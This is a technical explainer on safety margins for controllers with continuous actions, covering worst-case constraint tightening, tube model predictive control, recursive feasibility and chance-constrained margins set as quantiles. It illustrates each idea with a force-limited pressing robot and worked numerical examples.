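# Safety margins, constraint tightening and control barrier functions for limits on continuous actions

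## Limits on continuous actions and why controllers need a margin

A safety margin is the distance by which a designer moves a limit inward before giving it to a controller. Controllers set continuous quantities, such as how hard a robot presses, how fast a vehicle drives or how much of a drug a pump delivers. Often the quantity, or something it brings about, must not pass a certain value. A controller that aims exactly at that value will sometimes overshoot, because no controller predicts the results of its actions perfectly. The margin, written m, leaves room for this error. Process engineers, who run refineries and chemical plants, call it back-off. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad, 2014) defines back-off as the distance between the point where a plant actually runs and the point that would be best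 in theory.

A robot that presses a tool onto a surface gives a simple case. The contact force F must not exceed 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram mass. At each step the robot changes the force by an amount u, and the result is

F(next) = F + u + w

where w is an error. (The figures are illustrative.) Here F is the *state*, which Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe as the variables that suffice to characterise a system and predict its behaviour. The change u is the *action*. A *policy* is the rule that proposes an action in each state, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a machine learned it from data. The *model* is the controller's prediction of what comes next, in this case F + u. Whatever the model misses goes into w, the *disturbance*. All forces above 100 newtons make up the *prohibited region*, which the controller must never enter.

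### Limits on commands and limits on effects

Some limits apply to the command itself. Suppose the command u is a change in drive force, and the robot's drive tolerates changes of at most 10 newtons per step. The expression max(−10, min(10, u)) replaces any command outside that range with the nearest permitted one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) call this hard clamping in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. It keeps the output of any control law within the actuators' range, and it needs no model or margin because the controller computes u, so its exact value is available.

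The 100-newton limit applies to the resulting force, F(next). That force depends on w, which nobody knows until the step is over. Software can clip the predicted force, F + u, at 100 newtons, but it cannot control w.

Many real robots control force less directly than this. In *URF*, Shin, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained policies that output a virtual target, which pulls the arm toward it like a spring, and the stiffness of that spring. A low-level controller turns these outputs into motion, and the same target can produce different contact forces under different controllers. In one test, the robot had to follow a line on a rigid surface while keeping at least 5 newtons of contact force. A baseline policy used admittance control, which converts measured force into motion commands, and all 20 of its trials ended in a safety stop. In the plotted trial, the force repeatedly dropped to near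 zero and climbed toward 50 newtons. A policy that could also shift toward impedance control, which is steadier on stiff surfaces, completed all 20 trials. Clipping the virtual target would have limited where the arm aimed, but the contact force would still have depended on the controller and the surface.

An action's effects can also be delayed. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a motor that must keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum has a mass of 2 kilograms and a length of 1 metre. The motor supplies at most 3 newton-metres of torque, and the angle must stay within 0.3 radians of vertical. Clipping enforces the torque limit but does little to enforce the angle limit. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, the pendulum's weight exerts a torque of 20 sin θ newton-metres, which exceeds the motor's maximum once the angle θ passes about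 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is within its angle limit, but no permitted torque can stop it from falling past 0.3. The action that caused the violation came earlier, when every constraint still held. The pressing robot mostly avoids this problem because one step of negative u reduces the force.

### Why optimisation leads to the edge

Errors matter because controllers that optimise tend to operate close to their limits whenever the task rewards going further. For example, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, measure polishing quality with Preston's equation, in which the rate of material removal is proportional to tool speed and to force divided by contact area. If the robot is rewarded for material removed, it gets 2% more reward for pressing at 100 newtons than at 98, and nothing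 in the objective keeps it at 98. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes benchmark tests with the same incentive, in which reward keeps rising with forward speed but exceeding a preset speed counts as a violation. Qin and Badgwell (2003) report in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that the economic operating point in the process industries often lies where several constraints meet.

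*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one class of problems, every optimal policy uses its entire cost budget. In these problems, the policy maximises expected reward subject to a budget on expected total cost, there are finitely many states and actions, and every policy that would be optimal without the budget exceeds it. Each policy can be described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Any weighted average of two such descriptions corresponds to a third policy, whose expected reward and cost are averages with the same weights. Suppose the budget is 10, a cautious policy has a cost of 6 and a reward of 50, and the best policy without the budget has a cost of 14 and a reward of 90. Averaging the two equally gives a policy with a cost of 10 and a reward of 70, so the cautious policy was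 not optimal. Averaging with suitable weights improves any policy whose cost is below the budget in the same way.

The theorem concerns an average over whole runs, which is a weaker limit than one on every step. A policy whose average cost equals the budget exceeds it in some runs unless every run has the same cost. The theorem's condition also matters. In the line-following test of Shin and colleagues, pressing harder than the required 5 newtons has no benefit in itself, so a controller for such a task may stay far below its force limit and cross it only after a large error.

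When the reward favors forces closer to the limit, the pressing robot's policy measures F and commands u = 100 − F, so F(next) = 100 + w. If w is as likely to be positive as negative, the force exceeds 100 newtons on half of all steps. The chance of ten independent steps without a violation is about one in a thousand.

A more accurate estimate does not solve this problem. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) analyses a vehicle that starts at distance D from a wall, picks the highest entry speed it can and then brakes fully. At entry speed v and deceleration θ it stops after v²/(2θ), so the fastest safe speed is √(2Dθ). The controller does not know θ and uses the average of n noisy measurements instead. Its stopping distance is then D times the ratio of the estimate to the true value, so it hits the wall whenever the estimate is too high. If the noise is symmetric, this happens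 with probability one half for every n. If the wall is 50 metres away, the true deceleration is 8 metres per second squared and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, then an overestimate of one standard deviation adds 2.5 metres to the stopping distance after 4 measurements. After 400 measurements it adds 25 centimetres, so the vehicle hits the wall at a lower speed but just as often.

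### The errors a margin may have to cover

The single letter w hides several kinds of error that behave differently, and some errors lie outside it altogether.

*Disturbance in the narrow sense* comes from outside or from changing conditions, such as a bump in the surface, or the wind and motor wear that Hsu and colleagues give as examples. It varies from step to step, and the symmetric picture above describes it reasonably well.

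*Model error* recurs on every attempt. Kim and Sloth simulated a polishing robot whose model assumed a surface stiffness of 1000 when the true value was 1400. With the same ratio, the pressing robot would produce 1.4 newtons for every newton commanded. At 90 newtons the policy commands +10 and gets +14, which takes it to 104. It corrects by −4, gets −5.6 and reaches 98.4, and the next correction takes it to 100.64. The overshoots shrink, but the first approach from below breaks the limit every time, whereas random noise would break it half the time. Their simulation also included disturbances and a damping error, and a controller that made no allowance for uncertainty left its force bounds. The same controller also left them on a real arm polishing an aluminium plate. Kim and Sloth had deliberately set the nominal force target outside the bounds to expose any weakness, so the results show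 that such violations happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary work. According to *Enhancing Robustness in Robot-Environment Interactions through Passive Compliant Degrees of Freedom* (2026), engineers rarely know a surface's stiffness and damping exactly, and a controller tuned for one surface may overshoot on another.

*Measurement error* gives the controller a wrong estimate of the current state. If the force sensor reads 2 newtons low, a policy that targets 100 newtons applies 102, even with a perfect model.

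A controller that checks the force only at separate instants misses any *change between samples*. The force may be 99 newtons at two successive readings and 101 in between, and Hsu and colleagues warn that a proof about the time steps does not by itself cover the gaps. This matters more when the force can change quickly. In one trial by Shin and colleagues, the force rose at 57.5 newtons per second until the tool broke, which is about 0.6 newtons between readings at 100 readings a second and nearly 6 at 10 readings a second. Delay in filtering or computation has the same effect as slower sampling.

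The remaining source is *uncertainty about the limit*. Kim and Sloth derive their force bounds from a desired removal rate, so the bounds change when the tool passes over an edge and the contact area shrinks. In Shin and colleagues' trial, a tool broke at a peak force similar to that of a successful run, and they suspect that the speed at which the force built up caused the break. A limit on force alone may therefore be the wrong limit, and a vague limit makes the margin even harder to define.

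A margin covers only the errors its designer accounted for. Nabil and colleagues list measurement noise, modelling error, uncertain parameters and disturbances as causes of constraint violation, but their back-off derivation includes only random disturbances of known variance. This simplification is reasonable for a derivation, but a plant that uses the resulting back-off needs additional margin for the other causes.

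### What a margin leaves over

With a margin of m = 5, the robot aims at 95 newtons, so F(next) = 95 + w. The force breaks the true limit only when w exceeds 5. If w follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 newtons, that happens on about 0.6% of steps. This is the *residual violation rate*, which is how often the system still breaks the true limit with the margin in place.

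The margin also rules out some harmless behaviour. If the error never actually exceeds 3 newtons, a 5-newton margin is 2 newtons larger than necessary, and the robot gives up that extra force at every step. Forbidding safe behaviour unnecessarily is called *conservatism*. In the pendulum example of Wabersich and colleagues, the simplest of their safety filters (components that check each proposed action and change it where necessary) keeps the pendulum within a small part of the permitted angles. Too much caution can prevent a system from completing its task. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

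In simulations, adding a margin reduces constraint violations but may not eliminate them. In *A Control Approach for Nonlinear Stochastic State Uncertain Systems* (2023), a simulated vehicle whose controller treated its best position estimate as exact broke its constraints on 54 of 750 steps. A controller that took the noise into account broke them on 15, but needed about 7 seconds of computation per step instead of 0.07. Each controller was run only once, so the ratio is only a rough indication. *Approximate constrained stochastic optimal control via parameterized input inference* (2025) describes 50 simulations of a wheeled robot passing an obstacle. Raising a setting that kept the robot farther away reduced the total number of violations from 56 to 11 and then to zero. Fifty runs without a violation are good evidence of improvement, but a controller with a true violation rate of nearly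 6% per run would still produce that result one time in twenty.

### Per step or per run

A count of 56 violations in 50 simulations does not show how many simulations broke the limit, since at least one must have done so more than once. The steered vehicle's two runs had violation rates of 7.2% and 2% per step, but both broke the limit, so counting only the runs with violations would hide the difference between them.

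The gap between the per-step and per-run violation rates grows quickly with the length of a run. If the pressing robot has an independent 1% chance of breaking its limit at each of 1,000 steps, it will break the limit ten times on average, and the chance of a run with no violations is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. At 100 steps a second, such a run lasts ten seconds. To keep the chance of any violation to 1% per run, the per-step rate has to fall to about one in 100,000.

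The result of that sum depends heavily on violations being independent. If the error comes from a surface that stays too stiff all day, violations cluster in the same runs. In the extreme case, 1% of runs violate at every step and the others never do, so the rate is 1% both per step and per run. A per-step rate of 1% is compatible with any per-run rate from 1% to 100%, so a violation rate is of little use without its unit.

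Hsu and colleagues distinguish the probability of staying safe for all time from the probability of staying safe at each step separately or over a fixed horizon. Safety for all time is demanding because if every step carries the same independent chance of failure, however small, the chance of lasting forever is zero. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aircraft standard that defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. For a controller that acts 100 times a second with independent errors, that is about 3 failures in 10^15 steps, which is far too rare to confirm by counting.

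Neither rate measures how far a limit is exceeded. A robot that exceeds a 100-newton limit by half a newton on ten steps has a worse rate than one that exceeds it once by 30 newtons, but the second is more likely to crack the workpiece. For Saligrama's vehicle, more data shrinks the overshoot but leaves its frequency at one half. Whether the size or the frequency of violations matters depends on the consequences of exceeding the limit. Hsu and colleagues accept occasional failures from a robot vacuum cleaner but are warier of relying on probabilities in autonomous driving, where the extreme events that matter most are rare enough for a statistical assessment to miss.

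A larger margin reduces how much of the task a controller can do, and better control allows a smaller margin. Qin and Badgwell trace this argument to the first industrial applications in the 1970s, where steadier control earned little by itself and the money came from moving the operating point closer to a constraint. The reported gain for one refinery's main fractionator column was $150,000 a year. If the pressing robot could halve its errors, it could halve its margin at the same violation rate, work at 97.5 newtons instead of 95 and remove about 2.6% more material. A designer therefore has to decide how large the margin must be for the controller's errors and how much of the task is worth giving up for it.

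## Constraint tightening against worst-case errors

The most cautious way to choose a margin is to set it equal to the largest possible error. For the pressing robot, suppose engineers can show that the error w never exceeds 2 newtons in either direction, and write this bound as w̄. Then F + u + w stays at or below 100 for every possible w exactly when F + u is at most 98. No smaller margin works, because a planned force of 98.1 becomes 100.1 when the error is 2. *Constraint tightening* means replacing a limit in the controller's planning problem with a stricter one, in this case 98 instead of 100. The margin is harder to calculate when a controller plans several steps ahead, because errors can accumulate.

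### Planning several steps ahead

*Model predictive control*, or MPC, makes a new plan at every step. The controller measures the state and uses its model to plan a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*. It chooses the sequence that minimizes an objective function while satisfying every constraint, then applies only the first action before planning again. Planning ahead helps when actions have delayed effects, as with the pendulum. If the horizon is long enough, the controller finds that every plan that passes through 0.2 radians ends in a violation, so it turns the pendulum back before that angle.

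Measuring again at every step corrects errors only after they have happened. If the plan puts the force at 100 newtons and the error adds 2, the next plan starts at 102, already past the limit. The planning problem is then no longer *feasible*, meaning that no sequence of actions satisfies every constraint. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, addressed this by tightening the constraints in the planning problem. Ordinary MPC can tolerate some disturbance without this change, but Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, warn that with hard limits on the state, the amount it tolerates can be arbitrarily small or even zero.

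### From one limit to a set of limits

Write the real state as x = z + e, where z is the planned state and e is the accumulated error. Suppose the limit is linear, so that some weighted sum a·x must not exceed b. Since a·x = a·z + a·e, the limit holds for every possible error exactly when

a·z ≤ b − max(a·e)

where the maximum runs over all errors that can occur. The margin is the largest effect the error can have on this particular limit. Suppose two robots press on one plate that can bear 100 newtons in total, and each force may be off by 2 newtons. The errors can add up to 4, so the planned total must stay at or below 96. If something about the robots kept the two errors from exceeding 2 newtons together, a margin of 2 would be enough.

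With several limits, the permitted states form a set C and the possible errors form a set E. The planned state must then lie in

C ⊖ E = {z : z + e is in C for every e in E}

which mathematicians call the *Pontryagin difference*. It contains the planned states that remain permitted whichever error occurs. Placing a round table in a room works the same way: the table fits only if its centre is at least one table radius from every wall. If the force must lie between 0 and 100 newtons and the error between −2 and 2, the difference is the range from 2 to 98. When all the limits are linear, each one moves inward by its own largest effect. Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, compute these amounts one limit at a time, each with a small linear program. If the errors are too large for the permitted set, the difference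 is empty and no plan exists.

### Why the plan needs feedback

Suppose the pressing robot plans ten steps ahead as if it would carry them all out without reading the force sensor again. After j steps, the real force differs from the planned force by the sum of j errors, each at most 2 newtons. The margin for step j is therefore 2j newtons, which is 20 newtons at the tenth step and would equal the entire 100-newton limit at the fiftieth.

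This growth can make a reasonable task impossible. If the tool must press with at least 85 newtons to polish, both ends of the range from 85 to 100 move inward. Three steps ahead, the planned force must lie between 91 and 94. Four steps ahead, it would have to be at least 93 and at most 92, so no plan of four or more steps exists.

The calculation is too pessimistic because the robot will in fact measure the force and respond. A feedback rule inside the plan accounts for this. Let the robot add a correction of −0.5e to each planned action, so that it removes half of the current error at every step. The error then follows

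e(next) = 0.5e + w

and its largest size is 2 newtons after one step, 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3 after two, and 3.5 after three. In general, if a fraction ρ of the error survives each step, the margin j steps ahead is w̄(1 − ρ^j)/(1 − ρ), which never exceeds w̄/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5 that ceiling is 4 newtons, so the polishing robot can plan for forces between 89 and 96 however far ahead it looks.

The correction uses up some of the robot's action range. If the error can approach 4 newtons, the correction can approach 2, so a robot that may change its force by at most 10 newtons per step can plan changes of only about 8 at distant steps. Stronger feedback does not increase the range reserved for corrections in the long run. A robot that removes the whole error at once needs a margin of only 2 newtons at every step and still reserves 2 newtons for corrections. This advantage depends on a prompt response.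 If each correction takes effect one step late, correcting the whole error makes it swing back and forth without dying out, while correcting half of it still lets the error settle.

An ideal controller would choose the best response to every possible sequence of errors. Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty*, note that finding this policy is NP-hard, so in practice the computation becomes unmanageable as problems grow. Engineers therefore usually fix a simple form for the correction, as above. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, designed a correction of this kind for a two-wheeled balancing robot, with ρ = 0.815 and a horizon of 20 steps. With that value, the margin at the last step is about 5.3 times the one-step margin, compared with 20 times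 if the errors simply added up.

### Tubes

The planned path and the range of possible errors around it form a *tube* that contains every path the real system can take. Robust MPC of this kind plans the centre of the tube and keeps the whole tube inside the permitted set.

Chisci and his co-authors let the tube widen with each step of the plan, which gives the earlier margins of 2, 3 and 3.5 newtons. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) instead uses a tube of constant width, wide enough that an error that starts inside it never leaves. For the pressing robot, this tube extends 4 newtons to each side of its centre. The planner also chooses where the centre starts, as long as the measured state lies inside the tube. If the sensor reads 97 newtons, the plan may start at 96, and the feedback rule corrects the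 1-newton difference.

The constant tube caps the planned force at 96 newtons throughout, while the widening tube allows 98 at the first step. Parsi and colleagues cite a later comparison in which the widening version performed slightly better. Neither version makes the planning problem much harder to solve, because the designer calculates the margins in advance. Raković and Mayne (2005) described a tube controller whose optimisation problem is only slightly more complex than ordinary MPC's.

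### Making sure the next plan exists

A plan that satisfies every limit for ten steps can still leave the system in a state where no action satisfies the limits at the eleventh. To prevent this, designers require the plan to end in a *terminal set*. Once the system is in this set, a simple rule keeps it there forever (the set is *forward invariant*) and keeps every constraint satisfied, whatever errors occur within the bound.

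The pressing robot can use the rule "move halfway toward 96 newtons". If the current force is between 92 and 100 newtons, the next planned force is between 94 and 98, so an error of up to 2 newtons still leaves the actual force between 92 and 100. That range can serve as the terminal set. If the robot plans three steps ahead, the margin at the last step is 3.5 newtons, so the planned force at that step must be between 95.5 and 96.5 newtons.

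Under these conditions, if the robot has a feasible plan at one step, it will also have one at the next. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. Suppose the force is 90 newtons and the planned forces are 96, 96 and 96. The robot commands +6, and an error of +2 brings the force to 98. The robot can now reuse the rest of the old plan with its feedback corrections, which halve the 2-newton surplus at each step, and then add one step of the terminal rule. The new planned forces are 97, 96.5 and 96.25, which satisfy the tightened limits of 98, 97 and 96.5, and the last one lies in the required range. The controller may well find a better plan, but a plan built this way is always available.

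The argument works because the margins grow along the plan by just enough to cover each new error. When a state moves from two steps away to one, its limit rises from 97 to 98 newtons, and at most one newton of the new error can remain at that step. Further along the plan, the limit rises by half a newton and at most half a newton of the error remains. By repeating the argument, a designer who finds one feasible plan at the start can prove that the force stays within the limit at every later step.

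In this example the larger margins at distant steps do not lower the force the robot applies, because it can aim for 98 newtons at every step and replaces its plan of 98, 97, 96.5 before reaching the lower values. The margins have more effect on which starting states allow a plan. The feedback rule reserves up to 1 newton of action at the second step and 1.5 at the third, so the planned force can rise by at most 10 + 9 + 8.5 = 27.5 newtons. A plan must reach 95.5 newtons, so the robot must start from at least 68. With full correction and a target of 98 newtons, the terminal rule keeps the force within 2 newtons of its target instead of 4, but the lowest starting force rises to 72. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002), in *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*, studied this trade-off between a large set of starting states and a small final range. A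 longer horizon or a wider terminal set would let the robot start from lower forces.

The proof can fail if the margins along the plan come from a rougher estimate than the terminal set. Bujarbaruah and colleagues' method has this problem because it bounds the effect of model errors loosely along the plan but more exactly at its end. Their controller shortens its horizon at each step and, if it finds no new plan, continues with the latest feasible one. That plan already allows for every error within the bounds, so the constraints still hold. Fici and colleagues use slack variables, which let the planner exceed its tightened state limits for a large penalty. The planner can then return an action even in difficult states, but the proof does not cover plans that use the slack.

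### Tube size and computing time

The calculation so far treats the bound on w as a constant. When the model is uncertain, the error also depends on what the controller does. If the robot's actual change in force may differ from the commanded change by 10%, a command of +10 newtons can add as much as 1 newton of error, and a command of +2 newtons can add 0.2. After also subtracting the 2-newton disturbance, the limit on the planned force is 97 newtons for the large command and 97.8 for the small one. A planner that includes this effect can keep a smaller margin by using smaller commands near the limit. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) applies the idea to racing cars by adding the tube's size to the prediction model as an extra variable and tightening every limit in proportion to it. The tube stays bounded only if feedback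 shrinks errors faster than model uncertainty enlarges them.

Calculating the smallest possible tube can take a lot of computation. In *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019) compared several approximations on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. The stiffness could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 and the damping between 0.1 and 0.3, and a disturbance acted on the mass. They used each method to calculate the tube's size at the end of the same planned 14-step path.

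| Description of the tube | Optimisation variables | Inequality constraints | Tube size at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed shape, with detailed optimisation of its growth | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |
| Each face moves separately | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Fixed shape, with one number for its size | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| One number, with a coarser bound on model error | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| Ordinary MPC, without a tube | 14 | 84 | – |

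Reducing the number of variables from 18,173 to 30 makes the tube only 16% larger. Then reducing the number of constraints from 1,092 to 336 makes it almost three times as large. The terminal set in this example admits a tube size of at most 1, so the coarse bound would rule out this path, while the other methods keep the tube below that limit. Köhler and colleagues caution that such trade-offs depend heavily on the problem. In their example, most of the uncertainty came from the unknown stiffness and damping, which the coarse bound handles badly.

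More recent methods move the heavy computation to the design stage. Parsi and colleagues choose in advance how strongly the controller will respond to an error one step later, two steps later and so on, and select the responses that make the total tightening as small as possible. In simulations of masses connected by springs, this was about ten times faster than optimising the responses at every step. Compared with the widening tube of 2001, the objective values differed by at most 0.5%, but the method could find plans from more starting states. In one case, however, it found plans from fewer starting states than the older tube until Parsi and colleagues required every margin to be smaller than its older counterpart.

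Bujarbaruah and colleagues also calculate their error bounds in advance. On a two-variable example with plans of one to three steps, their controller needed 2 to 11 milliseconds per step, compared with 5 to 206 for a tube method. Its set of starting states was also about 4% larger. The speed-up may be different for longer plans or larger systems.

For nonlinear systems, an exact tube usually can't be computed in real time. *Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Silano, Sablé and colleagues, 2026) approximates one for a chain of two drones joined by rigid links. Mass, length and inertia may each differ from the model by about 25%. The controller calculates how sensitive each predicted quantity is to each of these parameters and derives a margin from that. In 500 simulations close to the limits, 58% of runs succeeded without tightening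 and 100% with it. Tightening raised the number of optimisation variables from 492 to 2,724 and the average computing time from 6.7 to 21.7 milliseconds. At 100 decisions a second, the controller has only 10 milliseconds for each, but Silano and colleagues expect compiled software to be fast enough.

That margin is an approximation, so the perfect score is not a worst-case guarantee. The calculation assumes that each parameter has a linear effect, an assumption that becomes less accurate for large deviations. It also combines the effects of six parameters as the square root of the sum of their squares. If all six parameters took their least favourable values at once, their effects would add, and six equal effects would total about 2.4 times the margin. Random draws rarely produce such combinations. Even apart from that, 500 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

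Tightening does not always reduce performance much. Fici and colleagues simulated their balancing robot from 5,000 starting states, and it recovered from 58.48% of them under each of tightened MPC, ordinary MPC and a fixed feedback law. However, their design bound on the disturbance was only 0.075 volts, compared with a motor range of ±2.2 volts, so the constraints needed little tightening.

### Worst cases that are rare or unknown

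Critics of worst-case tightening object that the margin restricts the robot at every step, while the errors that justify it may almost never occur. Suppose w is independent from step to step and equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2 newtons. With feedback, the margin three steps ahead is 3.5 newtons, but the accumulated error exceeds 3 newtons only about 0.3% of the time. Without feedback, the margin ten steps ahead is 20 newtons, and the error exceeds 15 newtons about three times in a million.

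These figures hold only if the errors are independent, which they are not when they come from a wrong model. If the error is +2 newtons at every step, the accumulated error reaches 3.5 after three steps and then approaches 4, as in the worst-case calculation.

A more serious problem is that the bound may be unknown or may not exist. A normal distribution, for example, has no largest value. If w is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons, it exceeds 2 newtons about once in 32,000 steps, or about once every five minutes at 100 steps a second. A robot that aims at 98 newtons then breaks its limit about that often. The proof that it never will assumes a bound that does not hold. Tight bounds can also be hard to derive analytically for models learned from data. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*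 (2026) describes this difficulty for a large learned model and sets its margins from measured prediction errors instead.

In hardware tests, Fici and colleagues deliberately disturbed the robot with voltage pulses of up to 1.4 volts, almost 19 times the bound in their tightened design. The robot recovered in one test and fell in another, where it was driving faster. Both tests used the fixed feedback law, so they do not show how tightened MPC would have performed, but its proof would not have applied to pulses of that size.

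Engineers who want a guarantee on every run reply that a low average failure rate is little help if a single failure is unacceptable. Silano and colleagues make this point about drones working close to structures, where even a brief violation may be too much. Probabilistic methods also need assumptions about how likely different errors are and how they depend on each other, which are often stronger than the bound that a worst-case method needs. Köhler, Andina and colleagues add that this bound can narrow during operation. Their controller discards stiffness and damping values that contradict its measurements, which shrinks the tube and adds about 2% to the computing time.

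The reply is convincing when the bound has a physical basis, such as a motor's maximum torque or a manufacturer's measured tolerance for a part. It is much weaker when w̄ is just the largest error in last month's log, because a larger one may occur next month. In that case the designer is already accepting some chance of a violation, and may do better to choose that chance explicitly and set the margin to match.

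## Chance constraints and margins for a permitted violation rate

A *chance constraint* requires a limit to hold with at least a chosen probability, instead of for every possible error. The designer picks the permitted violation probability, ε, and the pressing robot's limit becomes

P(F + u + w ≤ 100) ≥ 1 − ε

where P stands for probability. If ε is 1%, the force may exceed 100 newtons with a probability of at most 1% at each step.

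### The margin as a quantile

The robot has to choose u before w occurs, so it needs a version of this condition that involves only the planned force. The plan leaves a gap of 100 − (F + u) below the limit, and the real force stays within the limit exactly when w is no larger than the gap. Let q be the smallest value that w stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε. Statisticians call q the (1 − ε) *quantile* of the error. The chance constraint holds exactly when the gap is at least q, so the robot must plan

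F + u ≤ 100 − q

and the margin m equals q. Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015), in *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, prove this equivalence for every linear limit at every step of a plan, for linear systems with random disturbances. The designer can calculate all the quantiles in advance, so the controller does about as much work at each step as ordinary MPC. If the error has a largest value w̄ and ε is zero, the quantile is w̄ and the margin is the worst-case one.

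If w follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 newton, the margin is 1.6 newtons for ε = 5%, 2.3 newtons for 1% and 3.1 newtons for 0.1%. Lowering the permitted violation rate fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, reduces the robot's pressing force by about 1.5%.

Margins also grow more slowly along a plan than in the worst case, because independent errors partly cancel. Without feedback, ten accumulated errors have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 newtons, so the 1% margin is 7.4 newtons, about three times the one-step margin. A worst-case margin would grow tenfold over the same steps. With the feedback rule that halves the error at each step, the 1% margin never exceeds 2.7 newtons.

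### How much the tail matters

The normal margin depends on the *tail* of the distribution, meaning the probabilities of errors far from the average. Large errors are rare, so designers usually have little data about them. A more cautious designer might trust only the mean and the standard deviation σ. For every distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation, *Cantelli's inequality* guarantees that

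P(w ≥ m) ≤ σ²/(σ² + m²)

The proof uses the fact that, for any positive number t, an error w of at least m makes (w + t)² at least (m + t)². A nonnegative quantity reaches a given positive level with probability at most its average divided by that level, and the average of (w + t)² is σ² + t². The probability is therefore at most (σ² + t²)/(m + t)², which is smallest when t = σ²/m. Setting this minimum equal to ε gives a margin of σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

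*Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* (Priore, Bidram and Oishi, 2022) uses a bound between these two cases. The one-sided *Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality* applies to distributions with a single peak, and its bound is 4/9 of Cantelli's for errors of more than about 1.3 standard deviations. For small ε, this cuts the margin by about a third. The table gives margins in newtons for a standard deviation of 1 newton and adds two other shapes for comparison. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and a heavier tail than the normal distribution.

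| What the designer assumes about w | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.001% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equally likely anywhere within ±1.73 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Normal distribution | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.26 |
| Laplace distribution | 1.63 | 2.77 | 4.39 | 7.65 |
| Single peak (Vysochanskij-Petunin) | 2.81 | 6.59 | 21.1 | 211 |
| Mean and standard deviation only (Cantelli) | 4.36 | 9.95 | 31.6 | 316 |

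At a permitted violation rate of 5%, the three specific distributions give almost the same margin. At 0.001%, the Laplace margin is nearly twice the normal one, and Cantelli's margin is three times the force limit, so the robot could not press at all.

Cantelli's margin is large because it has to hold for every error distribution with the given mean and standard deviation, and no smaller margin does. Suppose the tool catches on an edge on 1.01% of steps, which makes the error 9.9 newtons, and the error is −0.1 newtons on all other steps. This error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 newton, and a margin of 9.8 newtons would break a 1% chance constraint. If a designer assumes a normal distribution and uses a margin of 3.09 newtons to get a 0.1% violation rate, but only the mean and standard deviation are right, the actual rate could be as high as 9.5%.

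Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) point out in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that Cantelli's inequality makes the margin much larger than necessary when the noise is normally distributed. The single-peak bound is a reasonable compromise if the designer can justify its assumption, but Priore and his co-authors warn that this can be difficult, especially over long horizons in systems where random quantities multiply each other.

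### From one step to a whole run

A limit of 1% per step gives little protection over a long run. According to *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023), many robot planners nevertheless constrain each planned position separately, which does not accurately bound the probability of a collision somewhere along the path. A *joint chance constraint* covers the whole run:

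P(F ≤ 100 at every step) ≥ 1 − Δ

Δ is the permitted probability of at least one violation per run. Calculating the actual probability exactly means integrating over the errors at all the steps together, which is usually impractical. Designers therefore tend to use *Boole's inequality* (the union bound), which bounds the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their separate probabilities. If the permitted violation probabilities for the individual steps add up to at most Δ, the joint constraint holds.

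A permitted risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, split equally, allows 0.001% per step. With normal errors, the margin is then about 4.3 newtons, compared with 2.3 newtons for 1% per step. The same total risk over a million steps, or nearly three hours at 100 steps a second, would need a margin of only 5.6 newtons. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) similarly bounds how far a system strays from its predicted path, and covering a run of T steps adds a term to the bound that grows with the square root of log T. The margin grows this slowly only if the error distribution has a thin tail. Under Cantelli's inequality, which doesn't assume a thin tail, a run a thousand times longer needs a margin about 32 times larger.

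### Where Boole's inequality wastes margin

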